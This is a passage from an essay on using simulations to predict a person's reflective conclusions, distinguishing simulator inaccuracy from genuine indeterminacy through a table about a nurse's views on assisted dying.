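Some disagreement between endpoints is tolerable. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares it to baldness, which is a good concept even though some heads are borderline cases. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which sets out a programme for AI that supports human flourishing, also doesn't assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

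### Inaccuracy and indeterminacy

A simulation is inaccurate if it wrongly predicts what the person would conclude. Her conclusion is indeterminate if equally reasonable ways of reflecting would lead her to different views. Suppose the real nurse could go through 100 equally good courses of reading and discussion, each starting from today, and a simulator ran the same 100 courses.

| Real courses that end in support for assisted dying | Simulated courses that end in support | Diagnosis |
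|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | Little indeterminacy, and the total is right |
| 95 | 55 | Inaccurate |
| 60 | 60 | Indeterminate, and the total is right |
| 60 | 95 | Indeterminate, and the simulation hides it |

Better data and better models can fix the second row, but they can't make the third row match the first, because no single prediction could be right for more than 60 of the 100 courses. In the last row, the simulator's most common answer matches the nurse's, but it gives her far too much confidence that reflection would settle the matter.

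In practice, nobody has the first column, so a simulated split of 60 to 40 could mean either that the nurse's conclusion really depends on what she reads or that the simulator has too little information about her, so its predictions vary. Adding relevant data about her would help distinguish these explanations, since it should reduce a split caused by missing information but not one caused by the reading. Researchers could also measure how reading order affects real people over a few days, then check whether the simulations show an effect of similar size.

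Indeterminacy weakens the argument from decay in one way, because a simulator can't miss a conclusion that doesn't exist. But some answers are still better than others. If none of the nurse's 100 courses would lead her to favour ending patients' lives without their consent, a simulator that reached that view would be plainly wrong about her. Conclusions that hold across nearly all courses, models and plausible descriptions of her are also the least exposed to decay, and many of them will be about what to avoid. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a distant, hard-to-understand version of humanity should find it easier to stop something than to demand it. When spread and muddle are too high, his AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer instead of guessing, and a simulator of the nurse could hand the question back to her.
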